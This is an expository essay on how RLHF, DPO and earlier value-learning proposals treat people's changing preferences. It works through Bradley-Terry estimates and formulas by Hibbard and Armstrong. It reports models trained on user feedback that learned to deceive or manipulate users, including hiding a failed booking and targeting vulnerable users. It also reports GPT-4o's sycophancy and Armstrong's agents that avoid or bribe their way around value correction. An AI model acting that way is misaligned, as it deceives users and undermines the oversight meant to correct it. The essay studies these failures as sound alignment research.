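The Atari system's reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, which would have helped by accident if the person's preferences changed, because older answers dropped out. The researchers said they did this to give enough weight to new answers, which might concern unfamiliar situations. It would have helped only a little, because questions became less frequent as training went on, so the latest 3,000 answers covered a longer and longer period. Ibarz and colleagues kept every answer.

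### Two months of comparisons

Suppose a person compares two options, A and B, 100 times in one month and 100 times in the next, changes her mind in between, and every answer is kept. For a single pair, the best-fitting difference in score is the logarithm of the odds, so 80 choices of A and 20 of B give $\log(80/20)\approx 1.39$.

| | Chose A | Chose B | Estimated score of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
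| First month | 80 | 20 | +1.39 |
| Second month | 20 | 80 | −1.39 |
| Both months together | 100 | 100 | 0 |

She had a clear preference in both months, but a model trained on all 200 of her answers represents her as indifferent, as it would someone who answered by tossing a coin. If she keeps her new taste, she will choose B four times out of five in the third month, while the model predicts an even split. The allowance for random answers doesn't help, because it changes the monthly estimates to about +1.61 and −1.61 but leaves the pooled estimate at 0.

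If most of the answers are old, the pooled estimate can have the wrong sign. If she makes 300 comparisons in the first month and 100 in the second, at the same rates as before, she chooses A 260 times out of 400. The estimate is then +0.62, which favours A, although she now prefers B.

Pooling can also favour an option she never liked best. Suppose A scores 0.69 and B scores −0.69 in the first month, their scores swap in the second, and a third option, C, scores 0.1 in both. Over the two months, C beats each of the others in about 52% of comparisons. A model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks C first, and an agent that maximises the learned reward produces C every time.

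Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make the general point about training on such data: changes in preference over time "appear as label noise". They propose a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward $r(x,a,t)$ of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ also depends on the time $t$. To estimate the reward at the present time $T$, they multiply each comparison's part of the loss by

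$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where γ is between 0 and 1, so that older comparisons count for less. In the two-month example, γ = 0.5 gives the first month half weight. The share of choices for A falls from 50% to 40% and the estimate moves to −0.41, which at least has the right sign. With γ = 0.1 it reaches −1.07.

Discounting older comparisons requires dates, which the records of Christiano and colleagues leave out. Someone also has to choose the discount factor γ, which involves the same trade-off between speed and noise as choosing the step size for an IRL estimate that keeps updating. Son and colleagues found that discounting beat methods that ignore time when preferences drifted, and did as well when preferences didn't change. They created the drift themselves, for instance by labelling early data with one reward model and later data with another, so the results don't show how much real preferences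 drift. The method also treats the drift as having outside causes and doesn't model any influence the AI has on preferences.

### Separating the goal from the behaviour

Ibarz and colleagues had shown that the method could work in games. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a research agenda for extending it to much harder tasks, such as writing a novel or running a business. They separated learning what to achieve, by fitting a reward model to the user's feedback, from learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning.

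The split has practical advantages. If the agent misbehaves, its builders can check whether the fault lies in the goal or in how the agent pursues it. They can also replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the reward model. The user only has to judge results, without knowing which of the agent's many actions produced them. All this assumes that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

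Reusing a reward model for a new agent also assumes that the user still wants what she wanted when she trained it. Carroll and colleagues say that, on one interpretation, reward modelling learns a person's initial reward function and maximises it from then on, which can lead to what they call "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

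The lock-in reading fits Leike and colleagues' proposal only after the builders stop collecting feedback and release the agent. Until then, the reward model keeps learning from the user's feedback while the agent trains. Leike and colleagues recommend continuing feedback because agents learn to exploit a frozen reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found that in three of the nine Atari games, agents trained on a frozen model did much worse than agents trained alongside a changing one. With continuing feedback, the model would gradually absorb some of Charlie's new views, mixed with his old ones.

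### Whose preferences, and from when

Leike and colleagues set aside what they call the preference payload, which covers whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences and when the agent should disobey. They consider only one agent and one user. They claim that their approach, given enough feedback, is neutral between ethical outlooks, users' preferences, and legal or social systems. Lambert and colleagues quote this claim and conclude that whoever builds an application has to decide whose preferences it includes.

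Restricting the problem to one user removes disagreement between people, but she can still change her mind, and more feedback does not determine which of her views should count. In the two-month example, a million comparisons a month at the same rates would still give a pooled estimate of 0. A builder who pools the data, discounts the old answers or freezes the model at release has chosen between the user's earlier and later preferences, perhaps without noticing, so the claim to be neutral is weaker than it looks even for a single user.

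Leike and colleagues also argue briefly that a suitable reward function exists. Their function rewards the agent only for those possible histories in which it behaves as the user intends. Because this reward depends on the whole history, it could cover histories in which the user changes her mind. But somebody would first have to decide which of those histories count as good behaviour.

### The list of challenges

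The agenda lists five challenges: getting enough feedback, judging situations that the feedback did not cover, reward hacking (where the agent finds loopholes that earn more reward than its designers intended), outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and agents that fail to do what a correct reward model rewards. Preference change is not among them. The second challenge covers change only in the situations the agent meets. Leike and colleagues say the list may be incomplete.

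The closest they come is discussing reward tampering, a form of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, including the user's feedback. They suggest strengthening the integrity of the software, hardware and feedback. That would help against an agent that forges answers, but not obviously against the robot that gives a woman a lasting taste for ready meals, because her later answers are honest and the software and hardware are intact.

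They mention another defence that applies more directly to her case. An agent that plans ahead can score future outcomes with its current reward model, which leaves it nothing to gain from changing its reward function. If that model captured her original tastes, the robot would do better to ask her what she likes. But it would also score her future dinners by her present tastes, even if she changed those tastes without its help.

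Leike and colleagues recommend running experiments in existing games and simulated environments. They suggest hiding the built-in reward from the algorithm and using it both to simulate feedback and to check the result. This made the agenda easy to start on. But as long as the hidden reward stays the same, a method that gives less weight to old answers in case the user has changed her mind will not score higher for doing so, and will often score slightly worse because it uses less of the data.

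## RLHF for language models, from fixed datasets to live user feedback

OpenAI researchers began applying reward modelling to text in 2019. Researchers can check a game-playing agent against the game's built-in score, but there is no such score for a good summary or a helpful reply. The labellers' answers became the only standard, which made it harder to notice if that standard changed.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

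Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it on four tasks: continuing a story cheerfully, continuing it with vivid description, summarising news articles, and summarising posts from the website Reddit. Labellers saw four outputs for the same text and picked the best. A reward model $r$ learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximise

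$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Without it, the model could drift into incoherent text that the reward model happens to score highly.

Training a model to continue stories cheerfully took 5,000 comparisons, and labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 labels. The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, yet labellers preferred the results to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick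 way to confirm accuracy. The reward model learned from the labellers' actual choices, which did not quite match what the researchers wanted.

Labellers had been answering questions while the model trained, as in the Atari experiments. This seemed to produce the best summaries, but the reward model might learn from a careless labeller's answers before anyone noticed. A bug in any part also broke the whole training run. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, where researchers collect answers, fit the reward model, and freeze it while the language model trains, then collect more answers.

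Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues adopted this plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred summaries from the smaller model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers also supervised the labellers closely. They ran a shared chat room, told labellers where they disagreed with the researchers, and dismissed the weakest.

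They considered the possibility of "labeler drift", a gradual shift in labellers' criteria as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect it, they included comparisons between an imitation model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and tracked how often labellers preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant. This is a sensible check, but it tracks a single average, which would not change if some labellers came to prefer longer summaries while others came to prefer shorter ones. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, so the training data included any drift the check missed.

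Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. Four replies give six pairs and nine give 36, so the rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

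Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. When two labellers who had produced training data judged the same pair of outputs, they agreed 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Labellers in a separate group, who had produced none of the data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

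### Disagreement and change look the same

Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which has no place for who made a choice or when.

Suppose many labellers judge the same pair and 84% of the answers favour reply A. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- Every labeller leans towards A but picks B 16% of the time, through haste or because the choice is close.
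- Each labeller is completely consistent, but 16% of them prefer B.
- Everyone prefers A for the first 84% of the project, then comes to prefer B.

The reward model gives A a lead of $\log(84/16)\approx 1.66$ in all three cases. In the first two, two labellers would agree about 73% of the time, much as the InstructGPT labellers did. In the third, labellers who judged the replies on the same day would always agree, and the model would give a higher score to a reply that nobody likes any more.

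A dataset with several dated answers for each pair could separate these cases. But most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, because additional labels would have cost too much. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this hides disagreement, and that following the average labeller may be wrong when a reply matters most to a minority. Having only one answer per pair also hides any change in preferences over time.

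"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether its reward model carried over to new people. It divided the labellers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups it was trained on. This is good evidence that the labellers shared a standard. A similar test with the data split by date would have shown how long that standard lasted.

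The preferences that labellers expressed may have changed during the InstructGPT project, because OpenAI changed the labelling instructions. Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore prefer a detailed but partly false answer when producing training data and reject it in the final evaluations, without changing her own opinions. InstructGPT still did well even though training and evaluation used different standards, so the difference was probably not large for most prompts.

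### Why fixed preferences looked harmless

Contractors who rank replies are judging them on someone else's behalf. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted, and noted that they might infer it wrongly. If a contractor's own tastes changed, her employer had good reason to correct her or ignore the change. The changing preferences that mattered were those of the users, who did not rank the replies.

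Collecting labels in batches also separated the language model from its labellers. The reward model was frozen while the language model trained, so the language model's outputs could not change how they were scored. The language model could affect people only between batches, when labellers read its latest outputs, and training had not rewarded it for changing their standards.

The most important protection was that each reply counted as a complete task. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the system draws a customer's prompt at random, the model replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. The next prompt does not depend on the last reply. Lambert and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into a contextual bandit, a series of choices in which none affects the situations that follow.

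Scoring replies one at a time removes the incentive to change the user. Suppose a flattering reply earns a reward of 6 and makes the user easier to please, so the next reply earns 10. A frank reply earns 7 and leaves the user unchanged, so the next reply also earns 7. Training on the total reward for both replies favours flattery, 16 to 14, but training on each reply separately favours frankness, 7 to 6.

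A reply preferred on its own merits may still change the user's opinions, and she may well send another message after reading it. The training objective has no variable for what she wants when she does.

### DPO and the reward inside the policy

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, simplified this procedure in 2023 by removing the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used, with its reward and its penalty. For any fixed reward $r$, the best policy is

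$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\{r(x,y)/\beta\},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its original probability, raised if its reward is high and lowered if it is low. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula to estimate how close their training came to the best possible result.

As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the next step is to turn the formula round and solve for the reward:

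$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both replies and cancels. That leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its starting point:

$$-\mathbb{E}_D\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

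Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing replies to a prompt, and $\sigma$ turns a gap in rewards into a probability. Engineers can minimise this loss without reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, with very little tuning.

For example, suppose the original model is equally likely to give reply A or reply B, people choose A 80% of the time, and β is 0.5. The reward gap that fits their choices is $\log 4\approx 1.39$. The best policy then favours A by $\exp(1.39/0.5)$, or 16 to 1, so it gives A 94% of the time. Anyone who has both the trained model and the original can recover the reward gap from their probabilities, since $0.5\times\log 16\approx 1.39$.

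DPO also still assumes a single reward. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) derives DPO with the reward for a given prompt and reply "assumed to be fixed". For the person in the earlier example who reversed her preference from one month to the next, the pooled reward gap is 0, so the model remains equally likely to give A or B after training. DPO also makes this less convenient to correct, because an engineer who suspects that preferences have changed has to retrain the language model itself, whereas the older method lets her refit a separate reward model and inspect it on its own.

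### Giving old answers less weight

Son and colleagues built their discounting of old comparisons into DPO, so that recent ones affect the policy more. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO for a different problem, noisy feedback, where some recorded choices are wrong.

These remedies can have opposite effects. Suppose a person chooses A 90 times in a row and then B ten times in a row. If an engineer gives each answer 0.9 times the weight of the next, the last ten answers carry about 65% of the total weight, and the policy moves towards B. If she instead assumes that 5% of answers are accidental reversals, she concludes that the person favours A about 94% of the time, up from the recorded 90%. Keswani and colleagues observe that reweighting could suit a change of mind while noise-robust training suits random answers, and that choosing between them requires knowing why the answers changed.

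Both methods treat the cause as lying outside the system. The discount depends on a comparison's date and on nothing the language model did.

Ignoring the model's own influence on preferences could make matters worse. Suppose the news assistant plays enough political stories to give its listener a taste for politics. Her latest comparisons now favour politics, and an assistant that discounts old data switches to politics sooner than one that pools everything. She would want this if her taste had drifted by itself, but if the assistant caused the change, discounting lets it respond quickly to its own effect on her. The assistant can't tell the two cases apart from the dated comparisons, which are the same in both.

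### What repeated moral judgments show

Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation is one of the more careful attempts to measure how much people's answers change. They recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of these, 404 completed the three sessions needed for the analysis, and 132 completed all five.

Each hypothetical patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. The six comparisons that people saw repeatedly had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

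The researchers then divided participants at the median on two measures: how often they gave the same answer to a repeated comparison, and how similar the models fitted to their successive sessions were. They counted 147 people as steady on both measures and 153 as unsteady on both. (Since the dividing line is the median, about half the participants would count as unsteady on each measure however consistent everyone was.)

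Next they trained predictors on these answers, including a small neural network for each person that adapts DPO's approach. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers had a smaller gap of 5 points, but made more errors than the personal models in every group.

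The gap alone doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because random answers are hard to predict too. The researchers also trained the network on one session and tested it on the later ones. For people who were unsteady on both measures, the network made more errors as more questions separated the test from the training. This trend was clear when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and borderline for the second. It is stronger evidence of change than the gap, because constant noise would not produce it. But the researchers selected this group for its instability, so the trend is weak evidence of how common such change is.

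The study covers two weeks of hypothetical choices by people who do not allocate kidneys professionally, and larger changes may take longer. It also concerns only drift, since no AI system replied to participants or could have altered their views.

### When users supply the feedback

Companies with millions of users can collect judgments from them more cheaply than from contractors. Users give explicit feedback when they press a thumbs-up button, and implicit feedback when they ask the same question again or close the tab. Lambert and colleagues warn that engineers may use these signals without asking how they will interact with later training and deployment.

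Live feedback weakens each of the protections that contractors and batches provided. The person rating the model is now its user, and she keeps using it after it learns from her, so its effect on her can show up in her next rating. If she rates a whole conversation, she judges it by the preferences she has at the end, which the conversation may have changed. This is why Carroll and colleagues say that RLHF can be read as maximising a person's final reward. Ouyang and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible even though those people do not want that.

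Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The settings included therapy-style conversations, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get higher ratings. For instance, a booking assistant learned to hide a failed booking because users who thought they had a ticket gave good ratings.

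In another version, only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics. The models learned to recognise them and behave badly only with them. This is hard to catch by sampling, because someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The average rating would also barely move. The researchers tried mixing in safety training and using other language models to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

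The researchers simulated the users and deliberately made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment does not measure how many real people would respond the same way. It does show that a model can learn to find such people through ordinary training if they exist and their ratings are used in that training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public a few months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI admitted that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

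According to the second account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model, and it released the update.

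OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the effect came from the ratings. But in its first account, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, a mistake that fits the history of the method well.

### Pleasing a user and changing what she wants

A model that tells a user her business plan is brilliant may only be giving her praise she already wanted. Her θ can stay the same, and a fixed reward function describes her well. The problem is then what the ratings measure, since she may enjoy praise and still prefer, on reflection, to hear about the hole in her budget. The model influences her preferences only if they develop differently than they would have without it.

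The GPT-4o episode is evidence that the model had learned to please users. OpenAI showed that its behaviour had moved towards what some users approved of, but published no measurements of what those users wanted before and after. Some users' preferences may have changed, particularly among those whose anger the model encouraged, but the accounts do not show this.

Williams and colleagues' booking assistant changes what the user believes but not what she wants. She wants a ticket throughout, and ends up wrong about whether she has one. Their therapy conversations come closer to changing preferences, since a model that endorses a harmful habit might strengthen the user's desire for it. But the simulated users were vulnerable from the start, and the models learned to exploit that vulnerability. To show that a model changes preferences, an experiment would have to track what similar users want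 with and without the model.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison with real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model, and others with a model less ready to agree. The first group became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. A difference between comparable groups is the right kind of evidence for influence. But the sycophantic model may have changed only their beliefs about who was to blame, which then made them less willing to make up, and the measurements do not show whether the effect lasts.

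In 2026, *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that an exchange could distort a user's view of reality, lead her to value judgments that are not really her own, or prompt her to act against her values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Transcripts can reveal only the potential for such effects, because they do not record what a user wanted before the conversation or a month later. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a system trained on those ratings would learn to produce more such conversations.

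## Early warnings that preferences change, 2004 to 2019

In 2012, thirteen years before OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described an AI that would score well by changing the people it served. He gave the formula that would cause this behavior and another that he thought would prevent it. Other writers of the period also asked how a machine could learn what people value, but most were worried about problems other than changing preferences, such as goals that nobody can write down or people who act against their own interests.

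### What people would want on reflection

The earliest of these works is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, so Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision from his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He proposes that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI should then act where those wishes agree.

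Only Fred's beliefs are wrong in this example, but the proposal also covers changes in values. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and the AI can predict that Fred will outgrow the hatred and be horrified at his earlier self, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky describes adding knowledge to a model of a person's mind, letting the model think for a year, or seeing what its opinions would be after fifty more years of growing up.

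His reason is that moral opinion has already changed so much. Most Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by much of America in 2000, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asks. An AI that followed a fixed list of principles would bind later generations to its programmers' mistakes.

Yudkowsky's warning concerns an idealised kind of drift in preferences. A forecast of how a man will change might show him growing bitter in old age, but an extrapolation leaves the bitterness out if he would not want it to count. Yudkowsky also allows for changes nobody can predict. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, he wants the AI to keep the options open and wait.

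Yudkowsky only briefly discusses the AI's influence on what people value. The AI would predict people's future values, but its own actions would be among the main influences on them. If it banned something now, people might grow up disliking it, and the AI could have used that predicted dislike as a reason for the ban. Yudkowsky notices this circularity and says he is still thinking about how to keep it from becoming an infinite regress.

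Yudkowsky's essay offers no mathematics, and he says that it describes what he wants and not how to do it. It leaves open who would choose the order of a simulated person's experiences, which may affect the result. A simulated person who first meets a priest may end up with different values from one who first meets a biologist. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different outcomes, and that the programmers' choice could have a huge effect. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

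Hibbard critiqued the proposal in 2005. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), Tarleton presented it as an approach to machine ethics that avoids programming in any one moral theory.

### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) supplied some of the missing mathematics. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learning agent's goal is reward itself, so a very capable agent would often work against people's goals. He proposed instead a value learner, which starts out uncertain about which utility function it should maximise and uses its experience as evidence.

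Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule for an agent of this kind as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u}u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w).$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far, $w$ is a way the world might turn out, and $C(u)$ is the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function. Suppose a delivery drone thinks its customer is equally likely to want ham or cheese, and the right sandwich is worth 1. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5. If the drone asks first, it delivers the sandwich she named in every world, so the expected value is 1.

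The drone gets this right because it judges each delivery by what it will know at the time. The forum post *Value learners and wireheading* considers whether this lets a value learner cheat by giving itself a utility function that is easy to satisfy. According to the post, it can't do so in the usual way, because the designers specify beforehand which experiences count as evidence for which function.

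The assumption of fixed preferences comes from $C(u)$, which doesn't depend on time. The drone is unsure what the customer wants, but the customer's preferences don't change while it learns them. θ is also fixed in the assistance game, introduced five years later. Dewey's warning was therefore about agents that pursue rewards, and his remedy kept the assumption of fixed preferences.

Hibbard and Armstrong soon built on his paper. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites it when discussing agents that hijack their own reward, and again as a model for an AI whose utility function scores states of the world.

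### Hibbard's AI that alters people

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn to recognise people's long-term life satisfaction and value it. He withdrew the idea in a 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, because such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had pointed out in 2005 and Dewey in 2011.

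The full argument appeared the same year in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Hibbard argues that a machine needs great learning ability to learn human values accurately, but that it isn't safe to give a machine that ability before it has learned them. He therefore splits the AI into two systems. The first watches people for a set period while separate, simpler agents talk to them, then produces a model of the world that includes each person's values. Hibbard argues that this system has no motive to interfere, because its only goal is to explain past events. The second system uses the model to act.

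To act, it needs a score for each possible future $z'$. One option is to ask the model of each person, as she would be in that future, to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1, and to average the ratings. In simplified notation, with $N$ people and a superscript for the version of the person who does the rating, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}u_d^{\,z'}(z').$$

Hibbard points out that an AI can raise this average by modifying people's utility functions so that they are easier to maximise. His remedy changes only the superscript:

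$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}u_d^{\,z_0}(z').$$

In the second formula, the person as she is at the start, $z_0$, rates the future. Suppose a violinist would rate a life of concerts at 0.8 and a life of staring at a wall at 0.1, but the AI could alter her so that she rated the wall at 1. Under the first formula, altering her scores 1, which beats the 0.8 for concerts. Under the second, altering her scores only 0.1, because the formula uses her initial ratings, which nothing the AI does later can change.

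A person can't rate a future she has never seen, so the design connects a model of her present self to an interactive simulation of that future, lets the model explore it, and then asks for a rating. Hibbard also closes two other loopholes. Only people on the initial list count, so the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. He also passes each rating through a curve that is steep at the bottom and flatter at the top, so the AI gains more by helping people who are badly off. If the curve is a square root, raising someone from 0.16 to 0.36 adds 0.2, while raising someone from 0.64 to 0.84 adds only about 0.12.

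Hibbard judges the future by people's present values because an AI that does so gains nothing by changing those values. This is a better reason for holding preferences fixed than convenience, and he doesn't claim that people stay the same or even nearly the same. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, he is scoring by the initial reward function. Anyone who objects to this has to explain what else would remove the AI's incentive to change people's values.

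The drawback is the veto that worried Yudkowsky. Someone from 1800 who explored a simulation of 2000 would probably have marked it down for many of the things that people now consider progress. Hibbard's design reduces this problem by updating the modelled values, so each generation's veto lasts only until the next update. In a later essay, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) stresses that these values "are not static", since the AI relearns them periodically, perhaps at every step.

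Updating brings back part of the original problem. At any given moment the AI has no reason to change the violinist's tastes, but if something it does for another purpose changes them, the next update adopts the new tastes and the AI serves those from then on. Updating doesn't rule out deliberate change either, because someone who hopes to learn to love opera would give a high rating to a future in which she does. Hibbard calls it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values have changed.

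This paper gives the clearest warning about influence in the period before 2019, and it includes equations. It won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, but Hibbard says it was then "largely forgotten". That spring, he had also debated the institute's director in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, arguing that the institute was too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values at all.

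Hibbard's influence is easier to trace on a related question, whether an agent would change its own utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) shows that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to do so will choose not to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) cites him in a classification of such agents. One type, called hedonistic, judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, so it gains by giving itself one that is easy to satisfy. Hibbard had found the same flaw in scoring people's futures by the tastes they will have by then, but the 2016 paper is about changes to the machine's utility function.

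### A learner that avoids the question

*The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI paper by Soares that researchers were citing by 2014, is about the gap between what people intend and what they manage to specify. Its opening example is a machine that has to cure cancer by eliminating cancerous cells from a patient's body, which it could also do by killing the patient. Soares discusses how a system might learn what to value from labelled examples or by modelling its operators' preferences. The abstract doesn't mention that preferences might drift or be influenced.

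Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote about influence on the machine's values rather than on people's. An agent that learns values from people while it works already has some values, and these may give it a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong suggested that it might question someone who is tired, or phrase a question to get the answer it prefers. In extreme cases, it might bribe or threaten the person.

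His main example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that is unsure whether it should value cake or death, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake a cake, which it will then value at 1, or cause three deaths, which it will then value at 3. The expected value of asking is 2, so it should ask.

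This can go wrong in two ways. An agent that judges its later actions by its present, divided values counts the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5. Asking then appears to be worth only 1, the average of the two, while not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The second failure can happen even if the agent does the sum correctly, when it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would give something up to hear the answer.

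Armstrong's solution is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the average of its possible later beliefs about which values are correct must equal its present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u)).$$

Under this rule, an agent that is certain it will hear "cake" must already value only cake. Armstrong found that the rule wasn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is cake and which is death. A reliable source is about to tell it that the right one is whichever it can make only one of. Cake and death remain equally likely, so the agent satisfies the rule, but it expects a value of 1 if it listens and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it would rather not listen. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He says it isn't clear how to build such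 an agent, and the condition may be too strong to be useful.

He also describes a simpler agent that is indifferent to having its values changed. When it switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, its designers add a correction, so that it now maximises

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u).$$

If an agent expects to achieve 8 by the new standard and would have achieved 5 by the old one, the corrected total is 8 − 8 + 5 = 5. It would have had 5 without the switch, so it has no reason to block or encourage the change. The drawback is that such an agent will give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present standard.

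All of this concerns what the agent comes to believe or pursue. A person the agent bribes to say "death" may not want anyone to die. The correct values do not change, and $C(u)$ again has no time index.

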